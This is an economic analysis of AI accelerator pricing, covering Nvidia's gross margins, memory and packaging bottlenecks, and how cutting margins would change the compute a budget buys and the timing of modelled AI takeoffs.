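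The earlier cases do not give a reliable date for such a fall. DRAM prices held up for about three years in the 1990s, and the polysilicon shortage lasted about four. The current memory shortage began in the second half of 2025 and would last longer than either if it continues through 2030, as SK Hynix forecasts. That is possible, since the three HBM makers may expand cautiously after so many busts.

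Long contracts may not protect the memory makers for the whole period. Many solar companies signed long polysilicon contracts when prices were near their peak, then renegotiated or paid to get out of them when the market price collapsed. SK Hynix's customers would have the same reason to renegotiate if they could buy much cheaper memory elsewhere.

Cheaper memory would also affect accelerator buyers less directly than cheap polysilicon affected solar buyers. If HBM fell from Bernstein's forecast of $53 per gigabyte to its 2025 price of $15, a B200 would cost about $9,100 less to make. Dozens of competing panel makers had to pass on their savings, but Nvidia could keep much of the $9,100 unless its customers had a good alternative.

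In all three industries, output grew a lot while margins fell. DRAM and solar prices collapsed because new factories produced more than buyers wanted at the old price, and Intel expanded production throughout the 1990s. None of these cases shows what would happen if Nvidia cut its margin while memory and packaging were still scarce.

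## How much more compute would the same money buy at lower margins?

If Nvidia's gross margin on its accelerators fell from about 80% to 50%, the same spending would buy roughly 30% more computing. At a margin of zero, it would buy about 45% more. The gains are this small because accelerators make up only about two-fifths of the cost of a data centre. These figures assume that factories can supply every chip buyers order, and that buyers can get the buildings and electricity to use them.

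### From margin to computing

When the gross margin falls from m to m′ and manufacturing cost stays the same, the number of chips a dollar buys is multiplied by

(1 − m′) / (1 − m)

A fall from 75% to 50% doubles the number of chips, and a fall from 75% to zero quadruples it. But a buyer with twice as many chips also needs twice as many servers, cables and cooling systems, and those cost as much as before. If accelerators are a share s of total cost, computing per dollar is multiplied by

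1 / [1 − s + s × (1 − m) / (1 − m′)]

Suppose s is 60%, so $60 of every $100 is spent on accelerators. Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% reduces the accelerator bill to $30 and the total to $70, so the original $100 buys about 1.4 times as much compute. At zero margin, the total falls to $55 and $100 buys about 1.8 times as much. If accelerators were free, the other $40 of costs would remain, so $100 could buy at most 2.5 times as much.

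*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) summarises a similar 2025 calculation by Bernstein, which found that GPUs made up 39% of the cost of a data centre and that cutting the chip margin from about 70% to 50% would pay for nearly 19% more racks. The formula gives 18.5%. The article also describes the 19% as a saving in total cost, but that saving is about 16%. The percentage increase in racks is larger than the saving because the additional racks are also bought at the lower price.

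### How much of the cost is accelerators?

In October 2026, Bernstein published a more detailed breakdown for Vera Rubin. It lowered its estimate for a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million and for a one-gigawatt data centre from $47.3 billion to $39.5 billion, partly because it cut its HBM4 forecast from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. Bernstein expects Nvidia to charge customers about 10% more than it pays for this memory. The same markup on $48 gives $53, so Bernstein's June forecast of $53 was probably the customer's price and overstated Nvidia's own cost.

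The next table multiplies Bernstein's rack costs by the 3,557 racks that fit in a gigawatt:

| Item | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs without HBM | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| HBM | $2.5 billion | 6% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| Memory for the central processors, and storage | $3.9 billion | 10% |
| Central processors and other rack parts | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
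| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling and other building systems | $5.0 billion | 13% |
| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

Rubin GPUs and their HBM therefore account for 42% of the cost. Bernstein's figures give a share of 42% for Google's Ironwood, 36% for Jalapeno (OpenAI's chip for running models), and about 30% for Helios (AMD's next rack). Bernstein warns that the shares for Ironwood and Jalapeno are less certain because Google and OpenAI publish less about their systems than Nvidia does.

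Estimates near 60% usually cover all computing hardware, not only accelerators. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of investment into $430 billion (60%) for computing hardware, $214 billion for physical infrastructure and $72 billion for networking. The computing hardware includes central processors, ordinary memory and everything else in a server. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion and holds about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks account for 57% of the cost, and accelerators are only part of that share.

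A buyer also has to pay for electricity, and chips need replacing much sooner than buildings do. Epoch AI accounts for this by converting purchase prices into annual costs, which include a return on the money invested. The annual cost is 24% of the purchase price for computing equipment and 13% for buildings. At these rates, Bernstein's Rubin data centre costs $6.4 billion a year for the racks and $1.7 billion for the site. Electricity adds $1.3 billion at Bernstein's fairly high price. Accelerators account for $4.0 billion of the $9.4 billion total. This is again 42%, because the chips' shorter life happens to raise their share about as much as electricity lowers it.

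Accelerators would make up a larger share of the annual cost if chips became obsolete faster. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 data centre costs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. With that shorter life, accelerators would account for nearly half of the Rubin data centre's annual cost.

### What lower margins would buy

The B200 has the best-documented manufacturing cost, so the scenarios below start from a GB200 data centre in 2025. Bernstein's 39% share works out to about $32,000 per GPU, within the range Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave. At a manufacturing cost of $6,340, the chip-level margin is 80%. The resource cost, which also excludes the suppliers' gross profit, is about $2,710.

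This section uses AMD's company-wide gross margin of about 50% in 2025 as an ordinary hardware margin. In the row with modest profits, suppliers charge $4,000 for the parts. That covers the $3,450 they spend per B200, including research, plus roughly 15% for investors. Nvidia then adds a 40% gross margin.

| Scenario | Price per GPU | GPUs for the same spending on GPUs | Extra computing for the same total spending |
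|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 price | $32,000 | 1 | none |
| Nvidia at a 50% margin | $12,680 | 2.5 times | 31% |
| Modest profits for Nvidia and its suppliers | $6,700 | 4.8 times | 45% |
| Nvidia at zero | $6,340 | 5.0 times | 46% |
| Nvidia and its suppliers at zero | $2,710 | 11.8 times | 56% |
| Free GPUs | $0 | no limit | 64% |

Cutting the margin to 50% brings most of the benefit. GPUs would then make up only 20% of what buyers spend, so eliminating the rest of the margin would add 11% more compute. Removing the suppliers' gross profit as well would add another 7%.

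The results are similar for Vera Rubin, even though its memory is more expensive. A Rubin GPU costs about $14,300 to make, assuming that HBM4 costs $30.60 per gigabyte, 80% of packages pass their tests and the other parts are at 2025 prices. It sells for $64,700 including its memory, a margin of 78%. If that margin fell to 50%, the same money would buy about 30% more compute, and at zero margin it would buy a little under 50% more. If suppliers also gave up their gross profit, the gain would be around 65%, assuming HBM4 costs $6 to $7 per gigabyte to produce.

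The gain depends more on the starting margin than on the chip generation. Bernstein assumes that Nvidia's margin is about 70%, closer to its company-wide margin than to the 80% implied by the cost of the B200's parts. If the margin starts at 70%, cutting it to 50% would let the same money buy only 19% more compute, and cutting it to zero 38% more. This suggests that the table's 31% and 46% are in the upper part of a range, although the parts-based estimate is better evidence of the GPU's margin.

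Nvidia also earns money on the equipment around its GPUs, whose price the table leaves unchanged. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, networking made up about 13% of a data centre's cost and central processors about 3%, so Nvidia's products could account for up to 55%. If Nvidia earned a 75% margin on all of them, the same money would buy 38% more computing at a 50% margin and 70% more at zero margin. Buyers get some of their networking from other companies, so the true gains would be smaller.

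All these figures are for a fixed budget. Companies might spend more on building data centres if accelerators were cheaper, and total compute would then grow by more than the table shows.

### Which margins could last?

Nvidia could afford a 50% gross margin. Its operating expenses in the October 2026 quarter were $9.2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达第三财季净利润增长105%至652.87亿美元，数据中心收入增110%* (2026), and its production costs were about $29.2 billion. If it had sold the same products at a 50% gross margin, its revenue would have been $58.4 billion instead of $115.8 billion. It would still have made an operating profit of $20 billion that quarter after paying for all its research.

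Nvidia would have needed a gross margin of 24% to break even on the same unit sales in the October quarter, or 14% if it had sold twice as many units with the same operating expenses. For the January quarter, it forecast $130 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 71% to 72% and $11 billion of operating expenses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those figures imply a break-even margin of about 23%.

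Nvidia would need to do more than break even, though, because it takes large risks on behalf of its customers. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. With an operating margin of 20%, Nvidia would make about $38 billion a year at that quarter's sales volume. If demand then fell and Nvidia lost a tenth of its commitments, it would lose about a year's profit. At its current margin, Nvidia earns that much in about six weeks. A company with lower margins would probably order less in advance, and its suppliers might then build fewer factories.

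Suppliers could not work at zero gross margin for long either, unless someone else, such as a government, paid for their research and new factories.

The scenario with modest profits avoids this problem and gives buyers almost as much computing as they would get with Nvidia at zero margin. It would require strong competition at several stages of the supply chain, since any company that still had market power could keep part of the saving. Even so, most of the possible gain does not require any company to give up all its profit.

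### How many years of progress is that worth?

Computing gets cheaper every year even when margins don't change. If performance per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, a one-time gain G is worth

years = ln(G) / ln(1 + g)

Performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year for AI chips, and it grew by about 32% a year for whole AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. Neither trend covers buildings and power, but together they give a reasonable range:

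| Scenario | Gain | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia at a 50% margin | 1.31 | 8–12 months |
| Modest profits for Nvidia and its suppliers | 1.45 | 11–16 months |
| Nvidia at zero | 1.46 | 11–16 months |
| Nvidia and its suppliers at zero | 1.56 | 13–19 months |

If chips were the only expense, five times as many GPUs per dollar would equal about four years of progress at 49% a year. Because buyers also have to house and power the GPUs, they gain only about one year of progress.

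A new generation of chips can increase the compute a budget buys by more than any of these scenarios. In Bernstein's June figures, which 卜 reports, $1 billion of investment buys 105.5 exaflops of peak computing power with Blackwell and 189.3 with Vera Rubin. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) That is 79% more, compared with a 64% gain if the GPUs in a GB200 data centre were free. With Bernstein's lower October costs, the gain from Vera Rubin is about 94%.

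The improvement can be even larger for particular tasks. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that early Vera Rubin hardware did five times as much work per dollar as a GB200 rack when running DeepSeek-R1. This result covers only one model on one pair of systems, so it is a poor guide to average progress, but the gain is far larger than any GPU price cut could achieve.

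Lower margins also give only a one-time increase in computing per dollar. If computing per dollar grows by 40% a year and Nvidia cuts its margin to 50%, buyers ten years later still get 31% more than they would have at the old margin, but annual growth remains 40%. If the margin fell gradually over five years, growth would rise to about 48% a year for those five years and then return to 40%.

Lower margins could leave buyers with less computing over a decade if they reduced spending on research. Suppose Nvidia's margin fell to zero, which would buy about 45% more computing for the same money, but annual progress slowed from 40% to 30% because the company cut its engineering staff. Buyers would be better off for about five years, then worse off than if the margin had not changed. These figures are only illustrative, because no one knows how much a given cut in research would slow progress.

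### How much money is in the gap?

Across the industry, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about $196 billion of chip sales. It estimates that the four largest US designers spent $52 billion on components, which leaves a gap of roughly $144 billion.

Nvidia's accounts support the sales figure. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives $193.7 billion of data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026, which mostly overlaps calendar 2025. Subtracting the $31 billion of networking revenue in AllInvestView's *NVIDIA Corporation Earnings Recaps* (2026) leaves about $163 billion for GPUs and the other computing equipment Nvidia sells with them. The remaining $33 billion of Epoch AI's total is plausible for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei combined. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the whole market at $220 billion, but that figure includes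 central processors for AI servers.

The $144 billion is 73% of sales, below the 80% margin on a B200, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values a TPU at the price Google pays its partners. The total therefore excludes the money Google saves by not buying from Nvidia.

The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, which also affects the gap. The spending total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* includes parts for unsold chips. Leaving out the parts for Nvidia's unsold chips would widen the gap to roughly $152 billion, and leaving out Huawei's sales would narrow it.

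Much of the gap is profit, but some of it pays for research, sales and administration, on which Nvidia spent $23 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if all of that spending were for accelerators, about $120 billion of the gap would remain, though the other designers also have to pay their staff from that. The gap excludes the suppliers' gross profit, which is part of the $52 billion that designers pay them. If suppliers keep 57% of that, as they do on a B200, their gross profit is about $30 billion.

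The $144 billion could have paid for the components of almost three times as many additional accelerators as the industry made that year, but not for the data centres needed to run them all. If accelerators were 39% of the cost of data centres, $196 billion of chips required about $500 billion of total investment. Selling the chips at the price of their components would have cut that to about $360 billion. Spending the $144 billion saved on complete data centres at the lower prices would have bought 40% more computing.

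## Would a takeoff shrink margins or widen them?

A takeoff would probably widen margins at first, because the value of compute can rise within months while new factories take years to build. Margins could shrink later if supply caught up and chip designers had to compete for customers. Nvidia would not necessarily collect the extra profit, since memory makers and cloud companies can also raise their prices.

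### What a price cut does when factories are full

The benefits of lower margins calculated so far assume that buyers can get every accelerator they can pay for, which they currently can't. In August 2026, NVIDIA told investors that its customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in fiscal 2028, but that it had enough supply to grow by only about 70%. That would leave about 15% of the forecast demand unmet. The company expects supply to limit its sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

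In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to roughly 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). According to 刘 (2026), in *英伟达财报电话会*, the new forecast also accounts for whether data centres will be ready and whether customers can raise the money, so components are not the only limit. The forecast is for revenue, which includes price increases, so the number of accelerators will probably grow by less than 75%.

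HBM and packaging were the tightest constraints on accelerator production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Even if they had bought all the remaining HBM and packaging, they could have made only about 11% more accelerators. Logic wafers were easier to get, but more of them would not have helped without more HBM and packaging.

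Supply can still grow within a year or so. At the midpoints of the estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory makers can also switch production from ordinary memory to HBM. If HBM takes 22% of their wafers, as TrendForce expects by the end of 2026, doubling HBM output would take 28% of the wafers left for other memory. Memory makers would also need more stacking and testing equipment.

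Suppliers decide whether to expand based on the price they receive, which a cut in Nvidia's own price does not raise. If a memory maker charges Nvidia more, Nvidia's margin may shrink while the memory maker gains a reason to build another factory. The decline in gross margin that Nvidia forecasts for January 2027 is of this kind. Supply could increase alongside it, but only because some of the profit has moved to the companies that own the bottleneck.

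### Short-run and long-run supply

A simple example shows why the effect of a lower price depends on how much time factories have to respond. Suppose that factories can make 10 million accelerators a year, that each has a manufacturing cost of $7,500, and that the number buyers want, in millions, is

Q = 27.5 − P / 2

where P is the price in thousands of dollars. At $35,000, buyers want exactly 10 million. If the seller cuts the price to $15,000, a 50% gross margin, they want 20 million but still get 10 million. Buyers save $200 billion a year and the world has no more accelerators than before.

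Half of the orders now go unfilled, so the seller has to choose its customers. The customers it chooses may keep most of the saving. A cloud company that buys an accelerator for $15,000 can still charge the same rent as before, because the number of accelerators for rent has not changed.

Now suppose that a takeoff doubles what buyers are willing to pay for any given number of accelerators. Demand becomes

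Q = 27.5 − P / 4

With the same factories, the price rises to $70,000. In the long run, suppliers can build more factories. If the $7,500 already includes an adequate return on those factories, the outcome depends on competition between designers:

| | Accelerators per year | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeoff | 10 million | $35,000 | 79% |
| Before the takeoff, with a price cut | 10 million | $15,000 | 50% |
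| Takeoff, same factories | 10 million | $70,000 | 89% |
| Takeoff, new factories, one designer | 12.8 million | $58,750 | 87% |
| Takeoff, new factories, competing designers | 25 million | $10,000 | 25% |

In the last row, each designer has $2,500 per accelerator for research, other expenses and profit. Buyers get almost twice as many accelerators as they would from a single designer, and they spend a third as much. A lower margin therefore produces more chips, but only once suppliers have built the factories.

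The single designer has little reason to want much more capacity. Selling 12.8 million accelerators instead of 10 million raises its gross profit by only 5%, because it has to lower the price on every unit. Nvidia is planning for very rapid growth and says it would sell more if it could get the parts, which suggests that it could expand sales with smaller price cuts than the example assumes. The example also leaves out the buildings and electricity that extra accelerators would need, which could become the next bottleneck.

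### Why margins could widen

In a shortage, the most a buyer will pay depends on what the accelerator can earn. Suppose that AI running on one accelerator does work worth $20 an hour, after paying for electricity and all other equipment. That figure is invented, but it is less than most programmers earn. Over four years of continuous use, the accelerator would earn about $700,000. If buyers had to bid against each other for a fixed supply, the price could approach that amount, less interest, and the gross margin on a module that costs $6,400 to make would be about 99%.

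Competition between AI developers would keep the price lower, since they would pass some of the value on to their own customers. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Colette Kress reported that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to 刘. GPU rents had risen over the same period. Some customers had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and B300 rents were more than 60% above their launch level. Nvidia chose these examples, and the doubling is the extreme case, but rental indices also rose during 2026.

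Nvidia has gained little from the rise in rents so far. Its gross margin increased by only 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, while memory makers' margins rose sharply and cloud companies collected more rent on GPUs they already owned. This is partly Nvidia's choice. Kress said the company charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with a finished site and the money to pay. An auction would almost certainly bring in more. Nvidia could therefore widen its margin in a takeoff by charging as much as buyers would pay, although that might attract regulators and new competitors sooner.

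New factories would come too late to prevent a price rise in a fast takeoff. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* reproduces Nvidia's November 2026 announcement of several expansions. Taiwan's Kinsus plans to multiply its capacity for making Nvidia's package substrates by more than 3.5, but most of the increase is due in the third quarter of 2028. The packaging company SPIL has until mid-2029 to deliver its additional capacity. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly in 2027, accelerator makers would have to rely mainly on factories that were already planned for the first years of the takeoff.

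Long contracts may also protect Nvidia from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that the company's bulk purchases leave rivals without enough production capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The agreements with Kinsus and SPIL partly support this, since both reserve the new capacity for Nvidia. But those factories might never have opened without Nvidia's orders, in which case the contracts took nothing from rivals. The argument is stronger for existing HBM and packaging lines, where one company's order can displace another's.

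Nvidia's figures suggest it is taking a growing share of spending on data centres. It puts its potential revenue per gigawatt of capacity at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at about $30 billion five years ago and $60 billion now, so Nvidia's share would have risen from 60% to 67%. This doesn't show that its margins rose, because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment around the GPU. The $40 billion is also slightly more than Bernstein's estimate for an entire Vera Rubin data centre, so Nvidia must be assuming a more expensive system.

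Electricity could limit the price of accelerators if it became scarcer than chips. Huang said buyers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. A company with no place to install more accelerators will not bid much for them, and whoever owns a site with a power connection can charge more. Accelerator margins might then stop rising even while total profit on compute kept growing.

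### Why margins could narrow

The best evidence that margins would narrow is that large buyers already design their own chips. Google pays much less for an hour on its own TPUs than for an hour on Nvidia's hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now developing accelerators too. On the August call, a Bank of America analyst asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in companies that wanted to replace its products. Huang replied that many custom chips can only run finished models, and only in one cloud, while Nvidia's systems can also train models and work in any cloud.

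Huang has an interest in saying so, but buyers' behaviour partly supports the claim. Amazon, which has its own Trainium chips, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between mid-2026 and mid-2028. In a shortage, a company that wants more compute may buy everything available, including hardware that costs more than its own. About half of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to smaller cloud companies, governments and other customers, few of which could design a chip. Custom chips would put more pressure on Nvidia's margin if their owners sold them to such customers, as Google has started to do.

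AI could make it much cheaper to design a chip and adapt software to it. Under the earlier assumptions about TPUs, a design that costs $3 billion pays for itself after about 122,000 chips. If AI engineers reduced that cost to $500 million, 20,400 chips would be enough, and many more companies could afford their own accelerators. AI that could rewrite and test programs cheaply would also weaken one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia.

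There is little direct evidence that this has begun to affect margins. Nvidia says that AI tools are making its engineers more productive, so it may use the same technology to stay ahead. A rival also needs time to manufacture and test a new chip, however quickly it finishes the design. Software might be easier to replace than hardware, since an AI system can test a translated program in minutes on existing machines.

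New competitors would not necessarily make accelerators cheaper while HBM was scarce. In the takeoff example with the same factories, buyers will pay $70,000 for each of the 10 million accelerators. If many designers had equally good chips, they would bid against each other for memory and packaging until their prices absorbed most of the $70,000. The designers' margins would collapse, but buyers would pay the same price and get no more accelerators. Manufacturing cost would rise several times over, while resource cost would stay the same.

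AI-assisted design could therefore move profit from Nvidia to the memory makers without helping buyers. Buyers would benefit more if new chips used less of the scarce parts. For example, if a new design did the same work with half as much HBM, existing memory factories could supply twice as many accelerators, provided packaging capacity grew to match. AI could also help build and run factories faster, but building a new competitor to SK Hynix or TSMC would take far longer than designing a new chip.

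Governments could cap prices. In the short run, a cap would work like the price cut in the example, where half of the buyers get no accelerators and the rest pay less. Officials would then have to decide who received the accelerators, and unless they also controlled rents, those buyers could keep the difference. A cap on designers' prices alone would do little damage to supply if memory makers could still charge enough to justify new factories. But a cap on memory prices could make the shortage last longer.

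A government could also buy accelerators. It might get a discount on a very large order, but its purchases would add to demand and raise the price for everyone else. Paying for new factories would do more to increase supply. Governments have mostly used export controls so far, which offer little evidence about price caps. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold H200s to customers in China under US licences and said that these sales lowered its overall gross margin. The sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

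Together, these forces would probably raise the profit on a unit of compute in the early years of a takeoff, even if Nvidia's own percentage margin fell. Kress has said that Nvidia may adjust its prices if competition changes, but the company still forecasts a gross margin of 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028. A broad decline in margins would probably require both more memory and several good alternatives to Nvidia, and neither is likely within two or three years at the present pace of construction.

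### Where Nvidia's profit goes

If Nvidia already spends some of its profit on increasing the supply of compute, a lower margin would release less money than it seems to. The additional money available for compute is

net gain = fall in Nvidia's profit × (1 − r)

where r is the share of that profit that already pays for accelerators or the factories that make them. For example, if a price cut saves buyers $100 billion but Nvidia stops $30 billion of such investments as a result, spending on compute can rise by only $70 billion.

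Nvidia's largest published commitment is to its suppliers. It rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, an increase of $111 billion in a quarter when the company's operating income was $77.5 billion. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that in August most of the total came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments, including support for customers, came to $540 billion by October.

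The $390 billion consists of commitments to buy parts, not profit that Nvidia has already reinvested. Nvidia expects to pay for those parts out of the sales they make possible. If revenue reaches $700 billion in fiscal 2028 at a gross margin of 72.5%, production will cost about $190 billion that year, so the commitments cover roughly two years of costs at that rate. Some of the $111 billion increase may reflect a higher price per gigabyte rather than more memory.

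Nvidia's purchase commitments still affect supply, because a memory maker can build a factory with less risk if Nvidia has agreed to buy its output. But Nvidia's growth forecast already depends on the parts it has ordered, so treating them as a benefit of lower margins would count them twice.

Nvidia has spent much less on building capacity directly. Its agreements with the packaging company Amkor are worth nearly $3 billion, including advance payments for factories in Arizona and South Korea. Its agreement with SPIL involves several billion dollars more. Nvidia paid shareholders $28.1 billion in the October quarter alone, so it could have put far more into factories if suppliers had been willing and able to build them faster.

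Another part of the profit goes to customers. By August, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, and by October it had provided $118 billion of guarantees, according to 刘. Developers can spend the investments on compute, often Nvidia's own. The guarantees help customers borrow and cost Nvidia nothing unless a customer fails to pay. In August, Nvidia expected AI developers that rely on this kind of support to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028.

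A price cut would partly replace Nvidia's financial support for some buyers. An AI developer would pay less for each accelerator but might receive a smaller investment from Nvidia or have to pay more to borrow. Buyers that receive no support, such as the largest cloud companies, would keep the full saving. Lower margins would therefore change which companies could afford accelerators, as well as how many they could buy.

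Dividends and share repurchases are the clearest source of money that a price cut would release. Nvidia returned about $54 billion to shareholders in the two quarters to October 2026, or 43% of its net income. Even if the other 57% had all gone into compute and factories, cutting prices by $100 billion would have released at least $43 billion. Payments to shareholders are also set to grow. At the end of October, Nvidia had permission to repurchase another $227.3 billion of its shares, and according to 刘 it plans to do so by the end of fiscal 2028, an average of about $45 billion a quarter.

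Shareholders may reinvest some of this money in AI, but they can spend it on anything. At a 50% gross margin, Nvidia would have made $20 billion of operating profit in the October quarter, less than it paid shareholders that quarter. But it could have stopped those payments and still had billions of dollars to invest.

Buyers could also spend what they save on cheaper accelerators on expanding supply. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Lower margins would then lead to more chips even when existing factories are full, though only after the new lines opened. The memory makers might still refuse, since extra factories would reduce their profits and leave them exposed if demand fell.

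### How takeoff models treat price and cost

Models of a takeoff often convert spending into compute, which requires an estimate of how much compute a dollar buys. Basing that estimate on manufacturing cost instead of sale price changes it, but usually by much less than Nvidia's gross margin would suggest.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI affects the wider economy. It assumes an H100 sells for about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. Research then improves the hardware, and investment adds to the world's stock of compute. A hypothetical planner chooses the investments that are best for consumers in the long run.

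GATE uses a planner to avoid choosing a market structure, so it has no seller who could raise or lower a margin. But the $30,000 price includes Nvidia's profit. For society, that profit is a transfer from buyers to shareholders, and only the resources used to make the chip are a true cost. A planner who could use those resources directly should therefore start from resource cost.

GATE's $30,000 covers only the GPU, and large clusters also need servers, networks, cooling and electricity, as the paper points out. In the 2025 GB200 data centre described earlier, all the other equipment and buildings cost about $50,000 per GPU. A model that used only the GPU's $32,000 price would underestimate the cost of compute, even though that price includes a margin of about 80%. For the whole data centre, removing the gross profit of Nvidia and its suppliers would cut the cost of compute by a factor of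 1.56, so it would be wrong to conclude that GATE makes compute ten times too expensive.

GATE also makes rapid expansion more expensive. Its formula implies that the average cost of new compute, compared with the cost when expansion is very slow, is

cost multiple = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

Here x is the amount of compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a sets the size of the effect, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. GATE considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The next table uses χ = 3 and a = 1 for illustration:

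| Compute added in a year | Average cost compared with slow expansion |
|---|---|
| Half of the existing stock | 1.6 times |
| As much as the existing stock | 2.3 times |
| Twice the existing stock | 4.3 times |

These rising costs reduce the benefit of a lower starting price. Suppose the planner spends enough to add as much compute as already exists. If the price of every unit fell by a factor of 1.56, the same spending would add 28% more compute, rather than the 56% more it would add if costs didn't rise. For a 1.31-fold reduction, roughly what buyers would get if Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, the gain would be 17%. If supply were completely fixed, the gain would be zero.

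GATE may also count scarcity twice. The $30,000 price came from a period of shortage, so it probably included some scarcity rent. GATE then adds a cost for expanding quickly and treats all of it as a use of real resources, although part of it would be higher profit for memory makers and other suppliers. If the model separated resource cost from scarcity rent, it would show a less expensive takeoff for society, though not for the companies buying the chips.

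AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates the supply of compute from physical quantities. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, as chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and production grows by a factor of 1.65. Prices do not enter this calculation, so a lower margin would change the result only if it led suppliers to build more factories. Multiplying the forecast by 1.3 or 1.5 to account for cheaper accelerators would be a mistake.

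Such a forecast helps check models that start from spending. Suppose spending on accelerators doubles in a year and performance per dollar grows by 49%, its recent rate. Buyers should then get 2.98 times as much new computing power as the year before. If factories can supply only 2.23 times as much (1.35 × 1.65), performance per dollar can grow by just 11%. The rest of the extra spending goes to higher prices, and therefore to wider margins somewhere in the supply chain.

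Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model has this weakness if demand rises quickly. It calculates the effective compute available for AI from spending, hardware performance per dollar and software efficiency. A one-time fall in margins would raise performance per dollar and make the whole takeoff happen earlier, while a rise would delay it.

If compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, a 1.56-fold gain would produce a shift of less than seven months. GATE cites studies which found that software progress halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months. If that continued too, the shift would be three to four months, or about two months for the 1.31-fold gain. These are upper estimates because they assume that factories could fill every additional order.

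Margins matter least in the most extreme scenarios. The research organisation Forethought studies an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build factories and more robots with less and less human labour. Its speed depends mainly on how long a set of factories and robots takes to produce another set. Today's accelerator prices would affect who could pay for the first factories, but after several rounds of growth they would hardly affect the number of factories. Growth would be limited by physical constraints such as energy, materials and construction time, which cutting Nvidia's margin would not relax.
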